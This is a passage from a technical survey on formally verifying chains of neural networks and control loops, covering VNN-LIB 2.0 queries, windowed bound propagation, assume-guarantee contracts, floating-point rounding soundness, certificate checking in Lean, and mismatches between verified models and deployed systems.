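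Alberti and colleagues think that maraboupy most likely found a counterexample. However, it also reported counterexamples to four ACAS Xu properties that other tools proved, three of them only after CAISAR had added the scaling to the model. Its answer therefore needs checking. If it supplies an input, this is easy to do by running that input through the two original networks and seeing whether the class changes. In a second test, every verifier timed out when checking whether two networks' outputs always stay within 0.125 of each other. Merging networks allows existing tools to be used on such questions, but they may still fail to answer them.

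VNN-LIB is the standard language for these verification questions. Version 1.0 describes one network with one input and one output, so users have to merge a chain into a single network before they can state a property. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) argue in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that merging prevents the verifier from sharing bounds between copies of the same network, and that the merged file differs from the separate files that the real system runs.

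Version 2.0 allows a query to declare several networks, each with any number of inputs and outputs, and to refer to values inside them. A query can describe a chain by stating that each output of the first network equals the matching input of the second. This takes one equation per value, or 1,024 for a 32 × 32 greyscale image. Queries can also add, subtract and multiply values, which is enough to express a linear plant but not a tangent. The type rules catch an index outside an array or a comparison between different number types, but not a distance in the wrong unit.

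A query can also mark a network as equal to an earlier one, or as having the same structure with different weights. Roy and colleagues expect this to save a lot of computation, because a verifier can transfer bounds between the copies. In an unrolled control loop, however, bounds on the controller's neurons at the first step hold at a later step only if the later inputs lie in the range for which the verifier computed those bounds.

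A joint query also does not guarantee a joint analysis, because a verifier could bound the first network, use the equations only to copy the resulting box to the second, and lose the same information as before. PyRAT handles these queries using zonotopes that record relations between inputs and networks. Other tools may reject them, since the standard lets a verifier declare that it supports only one network at a time.

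In the 2026 contest, every benchmark in the regular track was available in both version 1.0 and version 2.0, and tools could fall back on 1.0 when they did not support something in 2.0. Four benchmarks in the extended track were available only in 2.0.

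## Dividing a chain that is too large to verify at once

A verifier that models a long chain jointly can run out of time or memory well before the last component, as happened after three steps for the braking car. It can instead divide the chain along its length, divide the set of inputs into cells, or prove a separate statement about each component. It can also keep the chain whole and, for example, treat only some ReLUs exactly or use several processors.

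### Handing over at only some interfaces

Sequential verification concretizes after every component, while joint verification concretizes only at the end. Between these extremes, a verifier can analyse several consecutive components jointly, enclose the result in a box, and use that box as the input to the next joint analysis. The window length is the number of components in each joint analysis.

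Sidrane and colleagues call this a hybrid-symbolic schedule. For their pendulum, which runs for 25 steps, the windows end at steps 10, 20 and 25. The first window works as follows:

1. Starting from the initial box, the verifier encloses the plant's nonlinear functions over the current box and computes a box for the next step. It repeats this until it has a box for step 9.
2. It encloses the plant's functions over the box for step 9, so it now has enclosures for all ten steps.
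3. It builds one model of the ten steps from these enclosures and the controller, starting from the initial box. It then finds the minimum and maximum of each state variable at step 10.
4. It discards this model and starts the next window from the box for step 10.

The handovers are at steps 10 and 20. The boxes for steps 1 to 9 only determine where the enclosures must be valid. The whole run consists of 22 one-step, two ten-step and one five-step calculations, each solving two optimization problems per state variable.

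With the smaller of two controllers, this schedule proved the pendulum's safety in 99 seconds. NNV, which computes a new set after every step, ran for 483 seconds without proving it. Over the first 20 steps, NNV's sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude larger. Sidrane and colleagues had to add support for discrete time steps to NNV themselves, though, so another implementation might do better.

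The practical window length varies between systems. Sidrane and colleagues used windows of up to 20 steps for adaptive cruise control, where joint analysis tightened the sets only modestly, but five steps for the cart with a rotating weight. Even with these short windows, analyzing the cart with its largest controller, which has three layers of 100 neurons, took over 18 hours. Checking only whether a violation was possible took less than nine minutes, although this query covered all 15 steps without a handover. Such a query is therefore worth trying before dividing the chain. However, each new property needs a new query, whereas computed boxes can be reused to check many properties.

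### Window length on a ten-stage chain

The next table shows how window length affects a chain of ten stages. The fourth column assumes that each stage has ten unstable ReLUs, so an exact analysis of w stages has up to 2¹⁰ʷ cases. The last column is for a different chain, which starts with a square of radius 1 and rotates it by 45 degrees at each stage. After ten rotations, the true radius is again 1.

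| Window length | Windows | Handovers | Cases in the largest window | Computed radius after ten rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | about 1 million | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | about 1 billion | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | about 10¹⁵ | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | about 10³⁰ | 1 |

A longer window can give a looser bound. Two rotations turn the square by 90 degrees, so a window of two always ends with an exact box. A window of five turns the square by 225 degrees into a diamond, and the corners of a box around it lie outside the set.

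Under the conditions of the theorem by Chen and colleagues, removing a handover while keeping the others never loosens the bound. A window of ten is therefore at least as good as any other schedule, and a window of two is at least as good as a window of one. The theorem does not rank windows of two and five, because neither schedule can be turned into the other just by removing handovers. The position of handovers can matter more than their number. A good place for one is an interface where only one number passes and no later component uses the earlier values, since a range for that number loses nothing.

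The amount of work also depends on the method. With back-substitution, the work for one window grows roughly with the square of its length. Longer windows also mean fewer of them, so the total work for the chain is roughly proportional to the window length. For example, one window of length ten takes about ten times as much work as ten windows of length one. Exact analysis becomes impractical at much shorter window lengths.

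### Choosing the schedule automatically

Sidrane and colleagues chose their windows by hand, whereas *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) automates the choice for a given time budget. The algorithm starts with a search phase, in which it analyses the first step, then the first two steps jointly, then the first three, always from the original input. When a longer search would exceed the budget, it switches to a jump phase and covers the remaining steps in windows.

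Suppose a ten-stage chain has a budget of 100 seconds, and the first four searches take 1, 4, 12 and 32 seconds. TTT divides each time by the number of stages that search covers and keeps the highest result, which rises from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8 seconds per stage. It multiplies this by ten to estimate the time for one longer search plus the remaining jumps. After the third search, the estimate is 40 seconds and 83 remain, so the search continues. After the fourth, the estimate is 80 seconds and only 51 remain, so TTT starts jumping. It covers the last six stages in two windows of three, because windows of four and two would end with a short jump and a looser final set.

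The search phase uses much of the budget on the early stages, which is useful because early errors can grow at every later step. In this example, the sets for the first four stages contain no handover error.

Sidrane and Tumova compare TTT with the hand-tuned schedules on the model car, using controllers with 100 and 200 neurons. They add up the volumes of the computed boxes over all steps and divide by the same sum for boxes around one million simulated runs. They calculate the same ratio for the boxes' radii. A ratio of 1 would mean the computed boxes are no larger than the simulated ones.

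| Controller | Schedule | Volume ratio | Radius ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons | Box after every step | 37.7 | 1.88 | 10.3 s |
| 100 neurons | Hand-tuned | 4.90 | 1.31 | 400 s |
| 100 neurons | TTT | 3.89 | 1.28 | 117 s |
| 200 neurons | Box after every step | 37.9 | 1.85 | 11.1 s |
| 200 neurons | Hand-tuned | 5.29 | 1.30 | 378 s |
| 200 neurons | TTT | 4.43 | 1.29 | 131 s |

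TTT took 71% less time than the hand-tuned schedule with the smaller controller and 65% less with the larger one, and its error was slightly lower. On the pendulum it took 21% less time with less error, and on the cart it took 24% less time with about the same error. The claim that TTT is "20-70% faster" refers to these reductions in time, and a 71% reduction means it ran about 3.4 times as fast.

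The volume ratios exaggerate the difference for any one variable, because volume multiplies the errors in the widths of the car's four state variables. The boxes from one-step analysis have less than twice the radius of the simulated ones. One-step analysis may therefore be good enough if the property has a wide margin, and it takes about a tenth of the time.

Sidrane and Tumova ran TTT with several budgets and selected runs that matched the hand-tuned error in less time. Someone with a new system would not know in advance which budget gives that result. A larger budget usually reduces the error. The time estimate can be wrong because the time for a joint analysis may grow exponentially with the number of steps. With an unlimited budget, TTT stays in the search phase and analyses every step jointly from the original input.

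### Splitting sets into cells

Splitting the input set reduces handover error, as it did for the ground robot, but dividing the range of each of n variables into k parts gives kⁿ cells.

The rotation chain shows how quickly this becomes expensive. With a handover after every stage, ten rotations enlarge a box by a factor of 32. If the verifier cuts the starting square into k × k cells, each cell has radius 1/k and grows to 32/k. The outermost cells have centres at 1 − 1/k, so the combined bound reaches

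1 + 31/k.

Splitting each variable into ten parts gives 100 cells and a bound of 4.1. Reducing the bound to 1.1 takes 310 parts per variable, or 96,100 cells. A window of two gives the exact bound without splitting.

With two such pairs of variables, the same precision takes 310⁴ cells, or about 9 billion. The pairs do not affect each other here, so the verifier can analyse them separately with 96,100 cells each. Sidrane and Tumova mention this approach, called decomposition, as another way to keep the number of cells manageable. It works when the variables fall into groups with little or no influence on each other, but a controller that reads all the variables usually makes the groups affect each other.

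Splitting at unstable ReLUs can also produce too many sets. For the cart with the smallest controller, NNV was tracking nearly two million polytopes by the eighth step and did not finish within 12 hours. Sidrane and colleagues proved the property in under four minutes using windows of five steps.

A verifier can split only the chain's input and propagate each part through the whole chain, or it can use a fixed grid at every interface. With a fixed grid, it computes the bounds on each cell's output once and reuses them at every later step, but it must round each result outward to whole cells, which adds error.

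Suppose each stage multiplies x by 0.9, starting from [−1, 1], and the grid cells are 0.1 wide. After one stage the range is [−0.9, 0.9], which fits the grid. After the second it is [−0.81, 0.81], which the verifier rounds back to [−0.9, 0.9]. The range never shrinks again, although the true range after ten stages is about [−0.35, 0.35]. Cells of 0.01 give [−0.37, 0.37] after ten stages, but the range still stops shrinking at [−0.09, 0.09].

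Longer windows reduce this error too. If the verifier rounds only after every second stage, each window multiplies x by 0.81, and the original grid gives [−0.5, 0.5] after ten stages. The taxiing and braking systems showed the same effect.

### A contract for each component

The verifier can also choose the set at an interface instead of computing it from the first component. Let A be a set of values that may pass from component 1 to component 2. The verifier then proves two statements:

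- For every x in X, f₁(x) lies in A.
- For every z in A, f₂(z) has the required property.

Together, the two proofs establish the property for the chain, because every value that component 1 produces is in A. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, since the second proof assumes what the first guarantees. The pair of statements is a contract between the components. Sequential box propagation is the special case in which A is the box that the verifier computed for component 1's output.

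With separate proofs for two components, the numbers of cases add instead of multiplying. If each component has ten unstable ReLUs, the separate proofs have at most 2,048 cases in total, compared with about a million for a joint proof. A developer who retrains one component has to repeat only that component's proof.

A is hard to find because it must contain every output of component 1 but no point at which component 2 violates the property. In the running example, suppose the property is s ≤ 1.2. If A is the box [0, 1] × [0, 1] for a and b, the first proof succeeds but the second fails at a = b = 1. Adding the condition a + b ≤ 1.2 to A makes the second proof immediate. The first proof still succeeds because back-substitution through component 1 shows that a + b never exceeds 1.

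This condition comes from working backwards from the property. The weakest assumption for component 2 is the set of all inputs for which component 2 has the required property. If component 1 doesn't meet this assumption, the chain itself violates the property. For a linear component, the assumption follows directly from the weights.

The weakest sufficient assumption A is harder to find for a component with ReLUs. Suppose a third component computes ReLU(s − 1) and its output must not exceed 0.2. The exact condition is s ≤ 1.2. A verifier given only the range [0, 2] for s would use the upper line 0.5s, which requires s ≤ 0.4. That assumption is sufficient but too strong, because components 1 and 2 together produce values of s up to 1. A contract proof may therefore fail because of the choice of A rather than a fault in either component.

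A contract may also need to include earlier values. In the loop where x′ = x + u, a contract that only keeps u in [−0.5, 0.5] allows x′ to reach 1.5. A better contract limits the difference between the command and its intended value, −0.5x, for instance by requiring |u + 0.5x| ≤ 0.1. Then x′ is within 0.1 of 0.5x and stays in [−0.6, 0.6]. For a perception network, the equivalent contract would limit the error of its distance estimate, not just the estimate's range.

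In a loop, one contract can cover any number of steps. If A contains the initial states and one step from any state in A leads back into A, the system never leaves A. The last example meets this condition with A = [−1, 1], since the next state is always in [−0.6, 0.6]. The verifier has to analyse only one step, but it must find such a set, and a set that is too small or badly shaped will not meet the condition.

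### Treating only some ReLUs exactly

Within a window, a verifier can limit the number of cases by treating a few ReLUs exactly and relaxing the others. Zhang and Xu's hybrid zonotope method ranks each unstable ReLU by the area of its triangle relaxation, which is −lu/2 for an input range [l, u]. It keeps the N ReLUs with the largest areas across all layers and time steps exact.

Encoding an unstable ReLU exactly adds one two-valued symbol, four continuous symbols and three equations. Relaxing it replaces the two-valued symbol with a fifth continuous one and still adds three equations. Encoding at most N unstable ReLUs exactly and relaxing the rest therefore limits the number of cases to 2ᴺ, but doesn't make the description smaller. With the input ranges fixed, raising N never enlarges the computed set, and the result is exact once N reaches the number of unstable ReLUs.

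In the running example, both ReLUs have a score of 0.5. The range of d − x, whose true value is zero, changes as follows:

| ReLUs treated exactly | Cases | Range of d − x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Only a | 2 | [−0.5, 0] |
| Both | 4 | 0 |

For s, triangles already give the exact range, so treating the ReLUs exactly would not improve it. The score does not take this into account, because it depends only on a ReLU's input range and not on how later components use its output. A ReLU with a large triangle may have almost no effect on the property.

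Zhang and Xu show the effect of N on a small recurrent network, which keeps internal values from one step to the next. The network has ten hidden neurons and imitates a simple controlled system. The set computed after five steps shrinks as N increases through five values.

### A faster model of the plant

The plant's nonlinear functions can also make a joint model too large. *Polyhedral Enclosures* introduces OvertPoly, which places a grid over the region of possible states and stores an upper and a lower value for each function at every grid point. It divides the grid cells into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and interpolates linearly inside each one. It adds two functions by adding their stored values.

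Products need a separate rule. OVERT rewrites xy as exp(log x + log y), after shifting the variables to make them positive, and bounds each of these functions separately. OvertPoly can instead enclose the product directly. For x and y in [0, 1], the conditions on z = xy are

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x + y − 1, z ≤ x and z ≤ y.

Over five steps of the unicycle model, this rule gave a set 56% smaller in volume than interval arithmetic did, and took 24 seconds instead of 20.

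OvertPoly also leaves out variables that do not affect the quantity being bounded. In the cruise control system, the update of each state variable depends on only two or three of the six. Leaving out the others reduced the running time from 186 to 12 seconds.

The next table compares OvertPoly with CORA and OVERTVerify, the program that implements OVERT's method. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify both used five windows of ten steps on the unicycle and one-step windows on the other problems.

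| Problem | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA | OvertPoly's extra volume over OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.1 s | 0.7 s | 0.7 s | 0.5% |
| Cruise control | 12.3 s | 110.9 s | 4.8 s | 1.5% |
| Cart with rotating weight | 562 s | 984 s | not proved | 3.5% |
| Unicycle | 3,941 s | 16,348 s | crashed | 59% |

The extra 59% on the unicycle is only about 12% in each width if spread evenly over the four variables, and in return the running time falls to a quarter.

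The difference is much greater with longer windows and more variables. On an aircraft model with six state variables, OVERTVerify exceeded a three-hour limit at a window of three steps, while OvertPoly stayed within it even at 20 steps. But at 20 steps, OvertPoly's sets were several orders of magnitude larger in volume. OvertPoly can therefore finish where OVERTVerify would time out, but its sets may be too loose to prove the property.

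### Using several graphics processors

If memory is the limit, the verifier can spread one calculation over several graphics processors (GPUs). *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two large-model training techniques to the library behind α,β-CROWN.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds between GPUs. On a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, using two GPUs reduced peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, the method avoids some communication between GPUs by using interval arithmetic for some intermediate bounds, which keeps the final bounds sound but can make them much looser. On image classifiers from the 2022 contest, they differed from the single-GPU bounds by less than 0.0000001 with one pair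 of divided layers, by up to 5.6 with two pairs and by up to 792 with three. For a long chain, this loosening could cancel the benefit of joint analysis.

Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights. When the calculation reaches a layer, each GPU collects the full weight matrix, uses it, and then deletes it. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide, fully connected networks. Before the calculation began, memory use was 80–90% lower, which is more than dividing the weights between two GPUs can explain. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the rest to additional buffers in the single-GPU version.

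The method also works with branch and bound, and completed a proof for a large CIFAR-100 network. But most of the memory then holds each neuron's adjustable slopes, which the method does not divide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that an early test, which seemed to show a 27-fold advantage over one GPU, had compared two versions doing different amounts of work.

If the input cells are divided among GPUs, each GPU can analyse its own cells from the start of the chain to the end without exchanging any bounds, provided that the model fits in its memory. The alternative is to give each component of the chain its own GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin rejected the equivalent arrangement for groups of layers, because back-substitution passes through the whole network and would have to move full weight matrices between GPUs.

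## Checking whether a bound can be relied on

Someone who receives a bound on a chain's output needs to know whether the bound is much wider than the true range, and whether the deployed system can produce values outside it. Running the chain on sampled inputs helps answer both questions. Floating-point rounding and mismatches between the model and the real system need separate checks.

### Finding where a bound becomes loose

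Running the network on sampled inputs gives a range for every quantity that passes between components. This range lies inside the true one, so the ratio of computed width to sampled width never understates how loose the computed bound is. If this ratio jumps at one stage, the cause is either that stage's analysis or the way bounds are passed into it.

The table shows typical results for the running example, with 1,000 random values of x in [−1, 1] and a box handover between the components.

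| Quantity | Sampled range | Computed range | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | [0, 0.998] | [0, 1] | 1.00 |
| b | [0, 0.998] | [0, 1] | 1.00 |
| s | [0.001, 0.999] | [0, 2] | 2.00 |
| d | [−0.998, 0.998] | [−1, 1] | 1.00 |

The jump occurs at s. Sampling component 2 alone, with a and b drawn independently from the box passed to it, shows whether component 2 or the handover is responsible. A thousand such pairs typically reach s = 1.96, and the corner a = b = 1 gives exactly 2, so the analysis of component 2 is tight for that box and the looseness comes from the handover. Back-substitution through both components confirms this: it removes the handover and gives [0, 1], which closes the gap. If the samples from the box had stayed near 1, the relaxation inside component 2 would have been the cause.

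The ratios for a and b are both 1, even though their box causes the problem. The width of a single variable doesn't show which combinations of variables can occur, so a jump may appear one stage after its cause.

With many inputs, an attack usually gives a better inner range than random samples. It follows the gradient to push one output as high or as low as possible, so it has to run separately for each limit at each interface. If a large ratio shrinks after an attack, it was mostly due to poor sampling.

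Cai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in control loops. One-step error arises within a control period, and multi-step error arises when the verifier rounds the result to whole grid cells. In their illustration, the exact set after one step is a curved triangle. The baseline method encloses it in a rectangle and marks the four cells the rectangle touches. After two steps, the method marks all nine cells in the plot, although the exact set has an area of less than three cells. Comparing the sets before and after rounding shows which error is larger, and so whether to improve the analysis of one step or to round less often.

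### "Unknown", counterexamples and replay

"Unknown" means that the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample, usually because its bound was too wide or it ran out of time. It is not evidence of a violation.

A counterexample is stronger evidence, but only about the model in which the verifier found it. In the running example, a complete verifier that receives only the box for a and b reports a = b = 1 as a violation of s ≤ 1.2, although no x produces that point. A relaxed model of the whole chain can also have false counterexamples. For the property d − x ≤ 0.4, the triangle relaxation gives one at x = 0, a = 0.5 and b = 0, but in the real chain a = 0 when x = 0.

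One should therefore replay a counterexample on the real chain:

1. Keep only the chain's original input and any disturbances, and check that they lie in the allowed set.
2. Run them through the original components, including the conversions between them, and recompute every intermediate value.
3. Check the property on the final output.

If the replay violates the property, the property is false for that system, whichever method found the input. If it doesn't, the result becomes "unknown", since another input may still violate the property. The model can then be refined at the first intermediate value that differs from the verifier's. In the example with x = 0, this is a, so the verifier could split that ReLU. If the counterexample contains only interface values, such as a = b = 1, a search must find an x that produces them before the replay can run. A bound such as a + b ≤ 1 shows that no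 such x exists.

When a verifier reports that a property holds, it gives no input that can be run through the network to check the result, so a bug in the verifier can go unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such bugs with networks trained to have counterexamples that standard attacks miss. It revealed bugs in three well-established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The networks are relatively small, so a verifier that passes may still have bugs that appear only on larger ones.

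One can run a similar test on one's own chain by asking the verifier to prove a false claim. In the running example, x = 1 gives s = 1, so a verifier that proves s ≤ 0.9 is unsound. If a sample from the looseness check falls outside the computed range by more than rounding can explain, either the verifier has a bug or the model differs from the system that produced the sample. The first interface where this happens is the place to start looking for the cause.

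### Rounding in the deployed system

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network stores each number with limited precision and rounds after almost every operation, so its outputs can differ slightly from those the proof covers.

Rounding can invalidate the rule that interval arithmetic uses for activation functions. The function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in real arithmetic, so its values at the endpoints of an input interval give its range over that interval. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual 32-bit version sometimes decreases. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003, because adding 1 to the larger input rounds the denominator up. If the input interval contains 15 and ends at 15.000003, a verifier that evaluates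 the 32-bit function at this endpoint gets an upper bound below the value that the network computes at 15.

Outward rounding prevents this error. After each operation, the verifier rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up to the nearest number it can store. With three decimal digits, for example, 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334]. For SoftSign, outward rounding raises the upper limit above 0.9375. Krukowski and colleagues use it in all their interval, affine and doubleton calculations, which they moved from Python to CAPD, a C++ library for rigorous numerical analysis. *No Soundness in the Real World* lists earlier verifiers that handle rounding errors, including the zonotope method by Singh and colleagues, although Krukowski and colleagues believe their approach is the first to do so.

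Outward rounding guarantees that the bound contains the exact real-number output. It does not guarantee that the bound contains the output of the deployed network, which may add the same numbers in a different order. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the order of addition matters:

| Order | Deployed result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ | 0 | [0, 2] |
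| (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 | 1 | [1, 1] |

Both intervals contain the exact answer, 1. But if the verifier uses the second order and the deployed network uses the first, the bound [1, 1] excludes the network's output, 0. *No Soundness in the Real World* calls a verifier practically sound only if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. Interval arithmetic meets this condition if the network always uses the same known order and the verifier matches the network's order, precision and rounding. Affine forms and back-substitution have the same limitation, because they also add numbers to compute the final range.

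The order of operations can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs that the network processes at once. These can differ between components of a chain. A perception network might run in 16-bit arithmetic on a graphics processor and the controller in 32-bit arithmetic on an embedded chip, while the physical plant does not round at all. A verifier that assumes the same arithmetic for the whole chain matches at most some of its components.

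*No Soundness in the Real World* shows that this problem can be serious. It uses networks designed to behave differently depending on precision or the order of addition, and every verifier in the study wrongly certified some of them. A malicious supplier could build such networks, but these results don't show how often verifiers wrongly certify ordinary ones.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tests a formally verified certifier on ordinary networks. The certifier computes exactly but assumes that the network does too. For three image classifiers, Murray found pairs of nearby inputs that the certifier declared safe but the running network classified differently. The certified distances were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic, so rounding matters much more for a component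 that runs at low precision. Researchers normally certify these models at distances of 0.141 to 0.3. At those distances, a search over ordinary test images found no failures in 32-bit arithmetic until Murray altered the weights to amplify rounding, which hardly changed the networks' accuracy.

Murray's own certifier adds an allowance for rounding. It bounds how far the floating-point outputs can depart from the real-number ones anywhere in the allowed region, and the correct class's lead must be large enough to cover this as well. The same idea works for a chain. Suppose rounding changes the output of component 1 by at most δ₁ and that of component 2 by at most δ₂, and component 2 enlarges distances by a factor of at most L₂. Rounding then changes the chain's output by at most

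L₂δ₁ + δ₂.

With δ₁ = 10⁻⁶, L₂ = 200 and δ₂ = 10⁻⁵, the total rounding error is 0.00021. This is irrelevant if a real-number bound meets its limit with 0.2 to spare, but if the bound only just meets the limit, the proof may not hold for the deployed system.

A rounding allowance can be too large. Murray found that GPUPoly, a verifier that also accounts for rounding, lost most of its 32-bit certificates on most of the models because of its allowance.

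Verifying the program code instead would capture the exact operations, but the tools are not yet reliable enough. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts for 11% of them and incorrect verdicts for 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

### Checking a certificate instead of trusting the verifier

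A verifier is a large program, and finding a good bound is much harder than checking one. The verifier can therefore save its intermediate results as a certificate, which a smaller program checks. For back-substitution, the certificate contains the range of each ReLU's input, the slopes and the linear bounds. The checker recomputes each step from these values without repeating the search for the best slopes.

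In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) build a certificate checker in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program checks mathematical proofs. They describe the network as a graph with a precise mathematical meaning. The same graph can be evaluated on numbers to run the network, on intervals to propagate boxes, or on affine bounds. A certificate that the checker accepts is meant to show that the property holds for the function this graph defines, even if the verifier that produced the certificate has bugs.

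The proofs cover only part of the path from a trained network to a running one:

| Part | Status in TorchLean |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the graph | Defined in Lean |
| Rules for interval and affine bounds | Proved for some operations |
| Conversion of a TorchLean program into a graph | Proved for a limited class of programs |
| Bounds from an outside verifier | Checked against the graph |
| Formal model of 32-bit arithmetic | Proved consistent with a rounding model, except for overflow and invalid values |
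| Match between that model and real hardware | Assumed |
| Code for graphics processors | Tested or assumed |

TorchLean proved none of 30 queries about MNIST networks with its own interval bounds and six with back-substitution. An external α-CROWN program proved 13, but George and colleagues count such results as trusted only once the Lean checker has replayed them. Here, a Python script translated the network and property files for Lean, and the replay used Lean's fast floating-point numbers, which its proof system cannot reason about. The six proofs therefore depend on both the script and that arithmetic. Using the formal 32-bit model removes the dependence on fast floating-point arithmetic but is much slower. In one controller experiment, a step that took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python took about 1,212 seconds with the formal model.

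TorchLean also rejects two components whose array shapes don't match, but this check, like the type rules of VNN-LIB 2.0, cannot detect a wrong unit.

### Whether the proof is about the right system

A correct proof can still be about the wrong inputs or the wrong function. *Vehicle* (2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect a proof about a network to the program around it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the full calculation as u(f(e(x))), where e converts a real-world input into the network's input, f is the network and u interprets its output. Steps such as resizing an image or normalizing its values belong to e, but verifiers often analyze only f.

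Leaving out e can change the size of the input set. Suppose the system divides each pixel's brightness by 0.25 before passing it to the network. A proof for changes of up to 0.1 in the network's input then covers changes of only up to 0.025 in the image. To cover changes of up to 0.1 in the image, the verifier must allow changes of up to 0.4 in the network's input.

Other mismatches change the function. George and colleagues list padding conventions, swapped array axes and errors during export as common causes. Some export tools record only the operations performed in one run, so they can miss a branch that other inputs would take. Roy and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute and that it changes between versions. They recommend recording the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions for every verification task. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users specify which number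 type the verifier should assume, which version 1.0 did not allow.

Comparing the values at every interface of the verified model and the deployed chain, when both run on the same inputs, can reveal many of these errors. Small differences are normal because of rounding. A difference by a constant factor, such as 3.28 between metres and feet, suggests a wrong unit. The test inputs should cover every branch and operating mode, since the comparison can only find errors that they trigger.

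The allowed input set may also omit cases that occur in use. The proof that s ≤ 1 in the running example assumes x in [−1, 1], but an input of 1.5 gives s = 1.5. If a sensor's noise limit comes from laboratory measurements, one can check how often inputs recorded in operation fall outside it. The deployed system can also check each input and switch to a safe fallback when it is outside the set. This is harder for images, because a box around one photograph covers small independent changes to each pixel but not a shadow or a different camera angle.

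When a learned image generator stands in for a camera, as in the systems that Cai and colleagues verified, the proof covers only the images the generator can produce. If the generator never produces fog or low sun, the proof does not cover those conditions, however tight its bounds are. Researchers can compare the controller's commands on real photographs and on generated images for the same state. A large difference shows that the generator is a poor substitute for the camera in that state, but agreement on a finite set of photographs does not extend the proof to all real images.
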